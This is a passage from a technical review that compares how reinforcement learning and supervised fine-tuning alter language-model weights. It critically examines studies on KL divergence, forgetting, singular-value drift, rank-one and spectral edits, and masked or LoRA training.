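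If each of 1,000 training steps can turn a subspace by up to 0.01°, the whole run can turn it by up to 10°. In a DAPO run without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues saw the divergence from the starting model rise steadily throughout training. They present this as evidence that the divergence stays under control, but it also shows that the changes from individual steps add up. A theory of the finished model would have to explain how much of this movement accumulates and how much cancels.

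### The learning rate in the same-base pair

Every part of the theory involves small steps, but a low learning rate produces those regardless of geometry. The two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, are useful for checking this. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained both on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty.

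| | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the training texts | the model itself | Qwen3-32B |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| Optimizer updates | about 560 | about 138 |
| Average on four mathematics benchmarks (base: 27.7%) | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Average on four non-reasoning benchmarks (base: 45.7%) | 53.2% | 21.1% |
| bf16 weights unchanged | 68.3% | 18.8% |

The training settings determine the number of updates in each method. Reinforcement learning ran for 140 steps, with each batch of 512 split into four, and SFT made one and a half passes over the data in batches of 512.

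The SFT learning rate was 50 times higher. At roughly one learning rate per AdamW step, a weight could travel at most about 0.0069 in SFT and 0.00056 in reinforcement learning, a ratio of 12. If the steps pointed in random directions, typical distances would grow with the square root of the number of updates and the ratio would be about 25. (Any decay of the learning rate during training would lower both ratios.)

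The share of visibly changed weights gives an independent estimate of how much larger the SFT update was. SFT left 18.8% of weights unchanged, compared with 68.3% for RL. Under the even-update model from the previous section, that difference requires typical shifts about six times as large. The training settings are therefore more than enough to explain the larger SFT update, without any steering by the pretrained geometry. A larger update should also cause more spectral drift and rotation, as Zhu and colleagues found when they compared these two models.

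Weight decay is a less likely cause, because even a decay coefficient of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by only 0.07% over this short SFT run.

Huan and colleagues also found that the SFT model's output probabilities differed much more from the base model's than the RL model's did, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. Their comparison can't show whether the higher learning rate or the teacher's texts caused this.

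### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, came closer to separating the two. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. The learning rates overlapped, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for GRPO. All runs used zero weight decay, which had made no significant difference in preliminary trials. GRPO had no KL penalty.

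At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal of theirs. On mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on unrelated benchmarks. These GRPO runs used 10 to 50 times the learning rate of Zhu and colleagues' RLVR runs, so a tiny learning rate can't be the only reason that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities.

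Many tasks have several correct solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy training tends toward the one whose outputs stay closest to the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence, and that this explains why the two kinds of training differ. They call this principle RL's Razor.

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 40% and B with 10%, both correct, and gives wrong answers the other half of the time. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 80% A and 20% B. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is $\log 2$, or 0.69, the smallest possible for any distribution with perfect accuracy. Training on an SFT dataset in which every solution is B would also make the model always correct, but the divergence would be $\log 10$, or 2.30.

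Each round of this process keeps the correct samples and fits the model to them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge to the closest perfect solution. The proof assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and a family of models with a special structure (an exponential family), in which every answer keeps some probability and a perfect solution exists. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't have this structure, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of an actual run. The theorem also covers only output probabilities, and two models with the same outputs can have very different weights.

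*RL's Razor* also tested a three-layer network, small enough to train many copies to convergence. The network learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at classifying pictures of clothing. Over roughly 500 runs for each method, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit), and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. Both figures use the divergence averaged over the original model's outputs. Averaging over the trained model's outputs, as the theorem does, gave an $R^2$ of 0.93 in the small network.

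In the digit task, where the closest perfect solution could be calculated exactly, SFT on labels from that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A second network, trained with SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning, matched its teacher on both the new and the old task. The forgetting therefore depends more on the texts or labels that SFT imitates than on SFT as a method.

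In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of the texts' source from the effect of counting wrong answers against the model. They trained on the science questions with all four combinations of these two factors.

| | Correct answers only | Wrong answers count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own current answers** | 1–0 Reinforce: low KL, little forgetting | GRPO: low KL, little forgetting |
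| **Answers from other models** | SFT: higher KL, more forgetting | SimPO: higher KL, more forgetting |

The 1–0 Reinforce method amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated throughout training. Its results resembled those of GRPO, which also learns from incorrect answers, so training on the model's own texts, rather than learning from mistakes, limits the divergence.

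The same work weakens the second link in the Three-Gate Theory, from small KL divergence to small weight changes. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did. The $R^2$ was 0.34 for the sum of the absolute changes and 0.58 for the spectral norm, the quantity in Wedin's theorem. Some runs had large weight changes and little forgetting, while others had small changes and a lot of forgetting. Since forgetting closely followed KL divergence, KL divergence can't have tightly determined the size of the weight change.

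Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare singular values or principal angles, so their results explain a difference in behavior better than the difference in geometry. They did find that every method produced full-rank updates, and that the sparsity of reinforcement learning updates disappeared in 32-bit training with no change in performance.

### Own texts without online sampling

The two Llama models tuned with DPO and SimPO trained on answers sampled from the starting model, so their stable geometry is consistent with an explanation based on the model's own texts, even though they used no online sampling. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a separate ranking model, and used the best and the worst as a pair. They did this once, before training began, and describe the setup as "closer to an *on-policy* setting".

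So these models show that the geometric pattern doesn't require continuous sampling, but not that it would persist if a model trained on text it didn't write. The learning rate could also explain the pattern. SimPO has no KL penalty, but Meng and colleagues still found low divergence from the starting model, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models.

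Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, using texts from other models, and it behaved like SFT. The loss has the same basic form in both studies, but the source of the texts, the outcomes measured and probably the learning rate differ, so the studies can't be combined into a clean test. Still, they make it unlikely that the choice between a supervised and a preference-based loss alone explains why the two kinds of training differ.

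Mukherjee and colleagues had already suggested in May 2025 that reinforcement learning's updates are sparse because the training texts are close to what the model already writes. They found that SFT on a model's own correct answers also produces sparse updates, and that KL penalties, gradient clipping and online sampling have little effect on sparsity. Methods such as DPO use fixed data, but they point out that developers often run SFT on the same data first, which brings the model closer to those texts.

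One of their cases, ORPO, fits this account poorly. ORPO combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage, and in this case it started from pretrained Mistral-7B with no earlier SFT and no on-policy data. It still left 76.9% of the weights unchanged by their measure. Small update steps would explain this more easily than training on familiar text would.

### The same learning rate with different texts

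Comparing runs at the same learning rate can show how much the training texts contribute to the size of the update. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, to count objects, read clocks and reassemble shuffled pictures. Every run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32.

The study compared three kinds of training. The first was ordinary SFT on answers from GPT-5.5. In the second, the model revised its own wrong answers using the GPT-5.5 answer as a reference, a checker discarded failed revisions, and the model was trained on the rest with SFT. The third was on-policy self-distillation, in which the model wrote an answer and a copy of the model that could see the reference supplied target probabilities for each token.

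Perplexity measures how poorly the starting model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

| Training | Median perplexity of the texts (3B, 7B) | Weight change relative to base | Gain on new tasks (points) | Loss on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-5.5 answers | 5.33, 5.90 | 0.65% | 52.9 | 16.6 |
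| SFT on self-revised answers | 1.62, 1.47 | 0.56% | 56.9 | 1.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 1.30, 1.30 | 0.41% | 19.3 | 6.2 |

(The perplexities in the last row are for the models' own wrong answers before training.)

More familiar texts led to only slightly smaller updates. Replacing GPT-5.5's answers with self-revised ones reduced the weight change by 14%, and even on-policy self-distillation moved the weights about 63% as far as ordinary SFT. In the 1.5B sequence of public models, the SFT update was 10 to 100 times as large as the RLVR update. Judging from Zhang and colleagues' results, the source of the texts probably explains a small part of that gap, and the learning rate and number of steps explain most of it. This evidence is indirect, because their tasks were visual and none of the three methods in the table trained on a reward.

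The self-revised texts reduced the loss on earlier tasks by a factor of 11, even though the weights moved almost as far. On-policy self-distillation changed the weights least but caused four times as much forgetting as SFT on self-revised answers. As in the small network of Shenfeld and colleagues, how far the weights move poorly predicts how much a model forgets.

AdamW's normalization helps explain why the weight changes were so similar in size. Because it rescales the gradient, a surprising text doesn't produce a much longer step than a familiar one. The total distance the weights move then depends largely on the learning rate, the number of steps and how consistently the steps point the same way.

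The texts can affect that consistency. When a model writes the texts itself,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers must continue to add up to 1. If the model trained on its own answers without any selection, the pushes would cancel on average. With a reward, only the differences between successful and unsuccessful answers are left. Another author's texts have no such cancellation. If the teacher begins every solution with a phrase that the student rarely uses, each example pushes the student toward that phrase, whether or not it helps to solve the problem. Repeated pushes of this kind could make an SFT update both larger and more organized.

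Zhang and colleagues found that training on more familiar texts spread the update over slightly more directions. Effective rank, which estimates how many directions an update uses substantially, averaged 1,398 for SFT on GPT-5.5's answers, 1,455 for SFT on self-revised answers and 1,506 for on-policy self-distillation, about 8% more than for SFT on GPT-5.5's answers. The updates from the two kinds of SFT were also more similar (a cosine of 0.27) than those from SFT on GPT-5.5's answers and on-policy self-distillation (0.14).

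Effective rank depends only on the singular values of $\Delta W$, so it doesn't show how the update aligns with the singular directions of $W_0$. *ISO* measured that alignment as the share of the update that changes singular values. This alignment is the part of the difference between SFT and RLVR that update size doesn't explain. Consistent pushes from a teacher's texts could explain it, and so could uniform rescaling through weight decay.

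Computing the same share for the three kinds of models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would help decide between these explanations. If the share were high for SFT on GPT-5.5's answers but near that of a random update for SFT on self-revised answers, the training texts would be the likely cause. High shares for both would suggest another cause within supervised training, and low shares for both would suggest that the strong alignment in *ISO* came from the particular settings of those SFT runs.

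## Which part of the update carries the new ability

To find which part of an update improves the model, several research groups have removed or replaced part of the weight change after training and tested what the model could still do. These tests are needed because the size of a part doesn't show its effect, since a very small part may produce the whole gain in accuracy while a large one has none.

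Some of these edits divide the update along its own singular directions, which are different from those of the base matrix. Like any matrix, the update has its own decomposition,

$$\Delta W=\sum_j s_j\,a_jb_j^\top,\qquad s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

The values $s_j$ are the singular values of $\Delta W$, and they don't determine how the singular values of $W$ change. For example, suppose the base matrix is 2-by-2 and diagonal, with entries 3 and 1, and the update adds 0.1 in the top-right corner. The update has only one nonzero singular value, so it is as concentrated as possible, but the singular values of $W$ only change from 3 and 1 to about 3.002 and 0.999.

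### A spike and a long tail

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, computed the singular values of the update $\Delta W$ for the linear layers of reward-trained models. In almost every layer, the first singular value is notably large, the next ones fall quickly, and the rest decline slowly in nearly a straight line. This long tail holds almost all of the update's squared Frobenius norm.

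They argue that such a regular tail must come from the training process and can't be random noise. But a square matrix of independent random numbers has a very similar tail. Its sorted singular values fall about twice as steeply over the first tenth of the list as over the rest, where the decline is close to linear. Only the large first value clearly sets the update apart from noise. (The tail may still do something useful, since singular values carry no information about directions.)

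It is unclear whether reward training produces more concentrated updates than SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates from every method they tried. In the *ReDraft* experiments on vision-language models, SFT on another model's answers gave slightly more concentrated updates than on-policy self-distillation, but neither method used a reward. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 result from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which reinforcement learning worked as well with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the update to a few directions, as with full fine-tuning. This seems to suggest that reward training gives more concentrated updates than SFT, but the result concerns how few directions reward training needs, and an unrestricted run may use many more.

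### One direction, amplified

The first term of the sum, $\Delta W^{(1)}=s_1a_1b_1^\top$, is the rank-one part of the update. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that this part carries most of the gain in reasoning and changes almost linearly during training. Their method, AlphaRL, predicts the later update from early checkpoints, which speeds up training by up to 2.5 times and keeps most of the reasoning performance.

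The experiment behind the first claim does more than discard the rest of the update. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the rank-one part must first grow to the length of the full update:

$$\Delta\widehat W^{(1)}=\frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|\Delta W^{(1)}\|_F}\,\Delta W^{(1)}.$$

The edit can scale up the rank-one part by a large factor. Suppose a 4,096-by-4,096 update consists of random noise plus one direction whose singular value is five times the largest in the noise. That direction makes up about 15% of the update's length, so the edit multiplies it by 6.5 to match the full length. Ye and colleagues say that without this scaling, the rank-one part would be too small to have an effect.

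The result shows that moving a long way in the leading direction is enough to produce the gain, but not that the rank-one part produces it at its original size in the trained model. If that part has little effect by itself at that size, the other directions must contribute.

Ye and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why one direction dominates. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the rank-one matrix $A\,\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input, $\delta$ is the error signal at its output and $A$ is the advantage. The whole gradient is an average of such matrices. But an average of many rank-one matrices can have any rank, so this doesn't explain why one direction should dominate. Nor does it explain why this should happen in reward training in particular, since SFT gradients have the same form.

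To test whether the rest of the update does anything useful, Ye and colleagues first removed it during training. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with number puzzles and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with school mathematics. Every 10 steps, they cut the accumulated update down to its rank-one part and continued from there. The training reward stayed well below that of an ordinary run, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They conclude that the discarded directions mostly help the model score well on its training questions, which they call implicit reward overfitting. Scoring the models from both kinds of run on the training questions under test conditions would check this more directly.

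Ye and colleagues then applied the rank-one edit once to finished models and tested them outside mathematics, where most scores fell. Qwen2.5-7B-R1's accuracy dropped from 74.3% to 71.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and from 77.4% to 73.2% on SafetyBench, a set of questions about safety. They infer that the discarded directions preserve abilities other than reasoning.

The starting model's scores suggest a different explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, presumably that model, scored 74.6% on MMLU and 78.3% on SafetyBench. Discarding the entire update would restore those scores, so the loss of the other directions can't by itself explain lower ones. The amplified rank-one part must have lowered the scores, though the other directions might have offset some of that effect in the full update. Repeating the tests with the rank-one part at its original size would help settle this.

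One model, Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1, improved on three of the four tests after the edit, with its SafetyBench score rising from 45.2% to 66.1%. Its training had included two rounds of SFT as well as GRPO, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the edit reversed some of the forgetting that SFT had caused.

In the same study, Ye and colleagues tested whether a LoRA update restricted to one direction finds the leading direction of full training. The two updates had a similarity score near zero, which they interpret as a lack of correlation. As printed, however, their formula multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result, whereas a true cosine adds up the products. With this formula, even two identical rank-one updates with random-looking entries would score only about 0.0007 in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so a score near zero does not show whether the updates are correlated.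 The angles between the directions are more useful, and they show that the output directions were consistently closer together than the input directions, perhaps because error signals vary less from one text to another than inputs do.

### Putting the old singular values back

In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues edited the trained matrix $W$ and left its singular directions alone. They used the model from the long 1.5B run and moved only its singular values back toward those of the base:

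$$\widetilde W(\alpha)=U_{\text{RL}}\big[(1-\alpha)\Sigma_0+\alpha\Sigma_{\text{RL}}\big]V_{\text{RL}}^\top.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the trained model, and at $\alpha=0$ it has the trained directions with the base model's singular values. The $\alpha=0$ model kept most of the gain from reinforcement learning. The reverse edit, which combined the trained singular values with the base directions, gave no comparable gain. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can reuse the base model's singular values, a property they call spectral inheritance.

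Both results are expected given the size of the edits. The drift in this run was only 3% of the update, so restoring the old values hardly changes the trained model, and the reverse edit changes the base model by the same small amount. Each edited model therefore behaves much like the model it was made from.

Most of the gain evidently doesn't depend on the singular-value changes that make up this 3% of the update, although very small changes to weights can have large effects. But the experiment doesn't show that singular values matter less than directions for a change of a given size. A fairer comparison would remove a random 3% of the update, or scale the singular-value changes up to the length of the full update, as in the rank-one experiment. Training only the singular values, which the next section covers, is also a harder test because the optimizer can change them as much as needed.

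### Swapping singular directions

In their August 2025 draft, Jin and colleagues made the opposite edit to card-game models that had finished SFT. They kept the trained singular values and restored the pretrained singular directions. Late in SFT, the models had lost accuracy on the variant with changed card values, and this edit recovered much of it. Restoring only the top 20% of directions, or only the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of the performance on the variant.

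Jin and colleagues also put the SFT directions into the models trained with reinforcement learning. Llama's accuracy on the variant fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, and Qwen's from 19.8% to 19.0%. They call this causal evidence that the directions found by reinforcement learning are essential to its success.

Replacing all the directions amounts to undoing the training stage. The edited matrix differs from the earlier one only in its singular values:

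$$U_{\text{old}}\Sigma_{\text{new}}V_{\text{old}}^\top-W_{\text{old}}=U_{\text{old}}(\Sigma_{\text{new}}-\Sigma_{\text{old}})V_{\text{old}}^\top.$$

Reinforcement learning barely changed the singular values, so putting the SFT directions back into the Llama model nearly restores the SFT model, at least in the matrices that the edit covers. The model scored 10.6% after the swap, close to the SFT model's 9.0%. The swap confirms that reinforcement learning changed the model's behavior through its weights, which was not in doubt, but it can't show which part of the change was responsible.

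The test set is also small. The September paper lists 234 test hands, and the August percentages are consistent with that total. With that total, Llama went from 38 correct hands to 25. If the two sets of answers were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Qwen got only about two fewer hands correct.

Partial swaps are more informative than full ones. In September, Jin and colleagues replaced the top $k$ directions for values of $k$ from 64 to 4,096, this time using directions from the SFT checkpoint that had done best on the variant. For Llama, restoring the top 768 or the last 1,024 directions brought back accuracy on the variant, while restoring the top 2,560 sharply reduced accuracy on the original game. Qwen's accuracy on the variant changed little. When they undid reinforcement learning in the same way, Llama got worse at both games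 whichever layers they restored, so the gain didn't seem to be confined to a few layers.

The same cutoff $k$ restores a larger share of some matrices than others. Llama's key and value matrices have 1,024 directions, so any $k$ of 1,024 or more restores them completely. Qwen's have 512 directions, so a $k$ of 512 is enough. In the August draft, Qwen's accuracy on the variant peaked at about 512 restored directions, which Jin and colleagues attribute to general reasoning in the strongest directions. But restoring 512 directions also fully restores Qwen's key and value matrices, so the recovery could come from those matrices and have little to do with strong directions in general.

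A partial swap can also damage a matrix that training hardly changed. Consider again the diagonal matrix with entries 3, 1.01 and 1, where training raises the last entry to 1.02 and so reverses the order of the second and third directions. Restoring the old top two directions and keeping the new third one gives

$$3\,e_1e_1^\top+1.02\,e_2e_2^\top+1.01\,e_2e_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&2.03&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

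where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the first two coordinate axes. The second axis now appears twice and the third has disappeared, although the update was only 0.6% of the matrix's norm. In a large matrix this mostly affects directions near the cutoff, but it means that a drop in accuracy after a partial swap may come from the edit itself. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments aren't a complete causal theory.

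### Projecting the update onto the base directions

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, combined the two kinds of decomposition. Their method, Subspace-Aligned Rewiring, first reduces the update to its own top $k$ singular directions, $\Delta W_k$. It then expresses the result in the singular directions of the base matrix and adds it back:

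$$M=U^\top\Delta W_kV,\qquad W_{\text{edited}}=W_0+UMV^\top.$$

A diagonal entry of $M$ strengthens or weakens an existing pair of input and output directions. An off-diagonal entry connects an input direction to the output direction of another pair, which Zhang and colleagues call rewiring. They imagine a model that recognizes side lengths along one input direction and angles along another. New connections could route both to an output direction that stands for the formula for a triangle's area. (This is only an illustration. They did not find such directions in a model.)

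Their most detailed test used DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They kept 1% of the singular directions and compared the edited model with several alternatives on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, running each version 32 times per problem. The percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 960 | Problems solved at least once |
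|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.7% | 304 | 24 |
| Full reinforcement learning | 40.3% | 387 | 23 |
| Subspace-Aligned Rewiring, 1% | 40.2% | 386 | 23 |
| Random projection, 1% | 36.7% | 352 | 24 |
| Only the diagonal of $M$ | 30.7% | 295 | 24 |
| Only the off-diagonal entries of $M$ | 38.5% | 370 | 22 |

Even on a fixed set of problems, sampling 960 answers gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points for one model and about 2.2 points for the difference between two. The 8.6-point gain from reinforcement learning is well outside that range. The edited model is clearly better than the base, but it could still differ from the fully trained model by a few points, even though their scores are nearly equal. The random projection's 3.5-point shortfall is some evidence of a real difference, while the 1.7-point loss without the diagonal could easily be chance. The choice of 30 problems adds further uncertainty.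 On AIME 2025, the edited model scored 29.0%, compared with 29.6% for full reinforcement learning and 24.0% for the base.

The diagonal-only result agrees with the spectrum experiments in *ISO* and has the same weakness. If $M$ covers all the base directions, its diagonal holds only a tiny part of a typical RLVR update, so keeping only the diagonal should leave the model close to the base whether or not singular values are important.

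Two of the three other models needed more than 1% of the directions. Zhang and colleagues tried several ranks and reported the smallest that kept performance within the test's variation.

| Reward-trained model | Rank kept | Base, AIME 2024 | Full reinforcement learning | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS (4B) | 10% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 1% | 74.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
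| OLMo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 30% | 22.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% |

Choosing the rank on the same test favors the edited models, because a lucky score can make a small rank look sufficient. The match is also less close in some cases, such as AIME 2025, where POLARIS lost 3.0 of the 11.8 points it had gained. The 7B model needed by far the largest rank, and it was the only one that started reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. Its gain of 28 points was also the largest, so it may have needed a larger rank simply because it had more to learn.

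The edit covers both attention and MLP matrices, and editing either group alone gave worse results. Zhang and colleagues stored the edited weights in fp16 because bf16 can round away some of the small changes.

### What the projection contributes

The most important control adds the same top 1% of the update to the base without projecting it. For DeepScaleR, single-answer accuracy was similar with and without projection. For the 32B model on AIME 2025, the unprojected version scored 75.5%, compared with 75.2% with projection and 75.8% for full training. The gain in single-answer accuracy therefore remains after a severe reduction in rank, but these results provide no evidence that it depends on alignment with the base directions.

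Zhang and colleagues argue that the projection helps when a model gets many attempts at each problem. With 256 attempts per problem, the projected DeepScaleR model solved 26 of the 30 problems and the fully trained one solved 25. With 32 attempts, the 32B model solved 28 with projection, 26 without it and 27 after full training. These differences of one or two problems are weak evidence. The base model for DeepScaleR solved 24 problems in one of the paper's tables and 23 in another, with the same number of attempts.

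The coding results are somewhat more reliable because they average over more problems. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, the 32B model scored 67.6% after full training, 68.2% with the reduced update and 69.1% with projection. Its instruction-following score hardly changed, from 92.4% before the edit to 92.1% after it. Here a reduced update at its original scale did little harm, which supports the view that amplification caused much of the damage in the rank-one experiments.

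The largest apparent benefit of projection came from merging two specialist models, but the reported scores seem likely to contain a copying error. When Zhang and colleagues added the mathematics update to a 1.5B coding model, the merged model scored 43.4% on AIME with projection and 36.3% without it. However, both mathematics scores for the version without projection are identical to those of a different merging method in another table, and its coding score is identical to that of the projected version. This comparison needs checking before it can count as evidence for the projection.

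### Where the edit fails

JustRL, another 1.5B model, was trained with reinforcement learning for more than 4,000 steps. The full model scored about 52% on AIME 2024, and the edited version scored about 43%. If JustRL's base model also scores about 32%, the edited version kept a little over half of the gain. Zhang and colleagues interpret this result as a boundary between reorganizing existing abilities and rewriting the model more deeply.

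The edit also worked less well when reinforcement learning on code began without a separate stage of SFT on code. Zhang and colleagues think the model must then learn new conventions, such as how programs read input and format output. When SFT had taught these conventions first, as in X-Coder, the edit recovered the full performance of the later reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues expect similar difficulties when a separately trained critic scores individual tokens, because its denser feedback can move the weights further.

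These cases are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the lost part of the gain lies outside the base directions. But a long run may also spread its gain over more directions of $\Delta W$ than the edit keeps. The control without projection could distinguish the two explanations, though they don't report it for these cases. If the control also lost half of JustRL's gain, the limit on rank would explain the loss. If it kept the gain, their explanation would be right.

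### A small part inside the principal subspace

Even if the edit really used only the top 1% of the base directions, its result would be compatible with the claim that RLVR learns off the principal directions. That claim is about where most of the update lies, whereas the edit tests which part of the update has an effect. Zhu and colleagues found that, in their vision-language model, keeping the top 20% of base directions left a median of 99% of the change unexplained. The small part those directions did explain could still account for the gain.

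An update $\Delta W$ changes the output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W\,x$, so its effect depends on the input as well as the update. Suppose an update has size 1, with 1% of its squared size acting on strong input directions and 99% on weak ones. The two parts then have sizes 0.10 and 0.995. If typical inputs have size 20 along the strong directions and 1 along the weak ones, the smaller part changes the output by about 2.0 and the larger part by about 1.0.

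However, the edit was probably not restricted in this way. Zhang and colleagues describe it inconsistently. Their algorithm keeps the top $k$ directions of both the base matrix and the update, but their derivation uses all the base directions. The reported size of $M$ fits the derivation better. If $M$ used only 15 of the 1,536 base directions on each side, the $M$ matrices for the whole 1.5B model would hold about 32,000 numbers, but Zhang and colleagues report 9.0 million. They also report 16.1 million numbers for the edited update, the size of a rank-15 update stored as two thin factors. So the 1% probably refers to the directions of $\Delta W$.

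The random projection result also suggests this. Projecting an update to a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix onto 15 random directions on each side would keep about 0.01% of its squared size. Adding so little of the update should barely change the model, yet its accuracy rose by 5 points, more than twice the standard error.

If the edit used all the base directions, the projection does nothing in a square matrix, because those directions span the whole space. In DeepScaleR, this applies to the query and attention output matrices. In the other matrices, the projection removes only changes outside the full range of inputs or outputs that the base matrix uses, and a random update would keep about a sixth of its squared size. If the model kept its whole gain after this projection, the result would be interesting, but it would concern the full range of the base matrix, including its weakest directions, so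 it would not be evidence that the gain lies in the principal subspace.

A direct test would use a stated number of base directions to define the principal subspace and split the update into two parts. One copy of the base model would receive only the changes inside that subspace, and another would receive the rest, both at their original size. If the second copy kept the gain, the gain would not require the changes inside the subspace, however well the first copy performed.

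## Training with the principal directions forced, frozen or protected

Editing a finished model can show which part of an update the model relies on, but not whether training could have produced the same ability with a different update. Several groups have tested this by restricting which directions training can change. If the geometry of a model's weights guides learning, the choice of directions should affect the result, even after controlling for the learning rate and the number of trainable weights.

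### Training only some of the weights

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RLVR while freezing some of the weights in its linear layers. They chose which weights to freeze using only the base model. One run trained only the principal weights (the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the base weights $W_0$), and another trained only the rest. They also tried training only a "safe" set of weights (all those that were small, non-principal or both) and only a random set of the same size. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

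| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 58.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or non-principal ("safe") | 74.0% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74.0% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result at both points, and the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose most slowly in that run. Training with the safe mask gave results close to those of full training, and the KL divergence rose at nearly the same pace as in full training.

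The fairest comparison is between the two halves, which contain equally many weights. The non-principal half scored about 1.5 points higher. This is moderate evidence, because sampling the answers gives a standard error of up to 0.8 points for such a difference and each row is a single training run. Without a run on a random half of the weights, we can't tell whether the principal half is unusually bad or the non-principal half unusually good.

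The safe mask's lead over the random mask is also fragile. At 500 steps, it comes almost entirely from AIME 2024, where the safe mask scored 40.3% and the random mask scored 34.7%. At 320 steps, the two masks were level on that test.

The principal-only run's deficit may instead come from bf16 rounding, which hides more of the changes to principal weights because fewer of them are small. The mask sizes imply that 41% of the weights in the small-weight mask are principal, yet that mask did about as well as the safe mask. Being principal therefore seems to be little handicap for a weight that is also small. Repeating the principal-only run in 32 bits, or at a higher learning rate, would test the rounding explanation.

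Freezing weights also shortens each step. AdamW moves every trainable weight by roughly the learning rate, so updating half the weights gives a step about 71% as long as updating all of them. Any mask that freezes half the weights should therefore slow the KL curve somewhat.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues included a similar sparse method as a baseline in *GeoRA*. With about a third of its weights trained, Qwen3-8B-Base scored within 1.6 points of full training on each of four mathematics tests. Like the safe-mask result, this shows that reward training can work without updating many of the weights, but not that it must avoid the principal ones.

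### Starting an adapter in the principal directions

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the update in another way. It freezes $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The update $\Delta W$ can then have at most $r$ nonzero singular values, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its scale. For a 1,536-by-1,536 matrix and $r=32$, LoRA trains 98,304 numbers instead of 2.4 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first, and $A$ starts at small random values, so the adapter is not initially biased toward principal directions.

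Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) showed that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning, even at rank $r=1$. The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with the learning rate tuned separately for each setting. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full training.

Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information a reward carries. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. If each answer provides one bit, the model has only 320,000 bits to learn, while a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters.

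PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts in the principal directions. Its name stands for principal singular values and singular vectors adaptation. It moves the top $r$ components of $W_0$ into the adapter and freezes what is left:

$$B_0=U_r\Sigma_r^{1/2},\qquad A_0=\Sigma_r^{1/2}V_r^\top,\qquad W=(W_0-B_0A_0)+BA.$$

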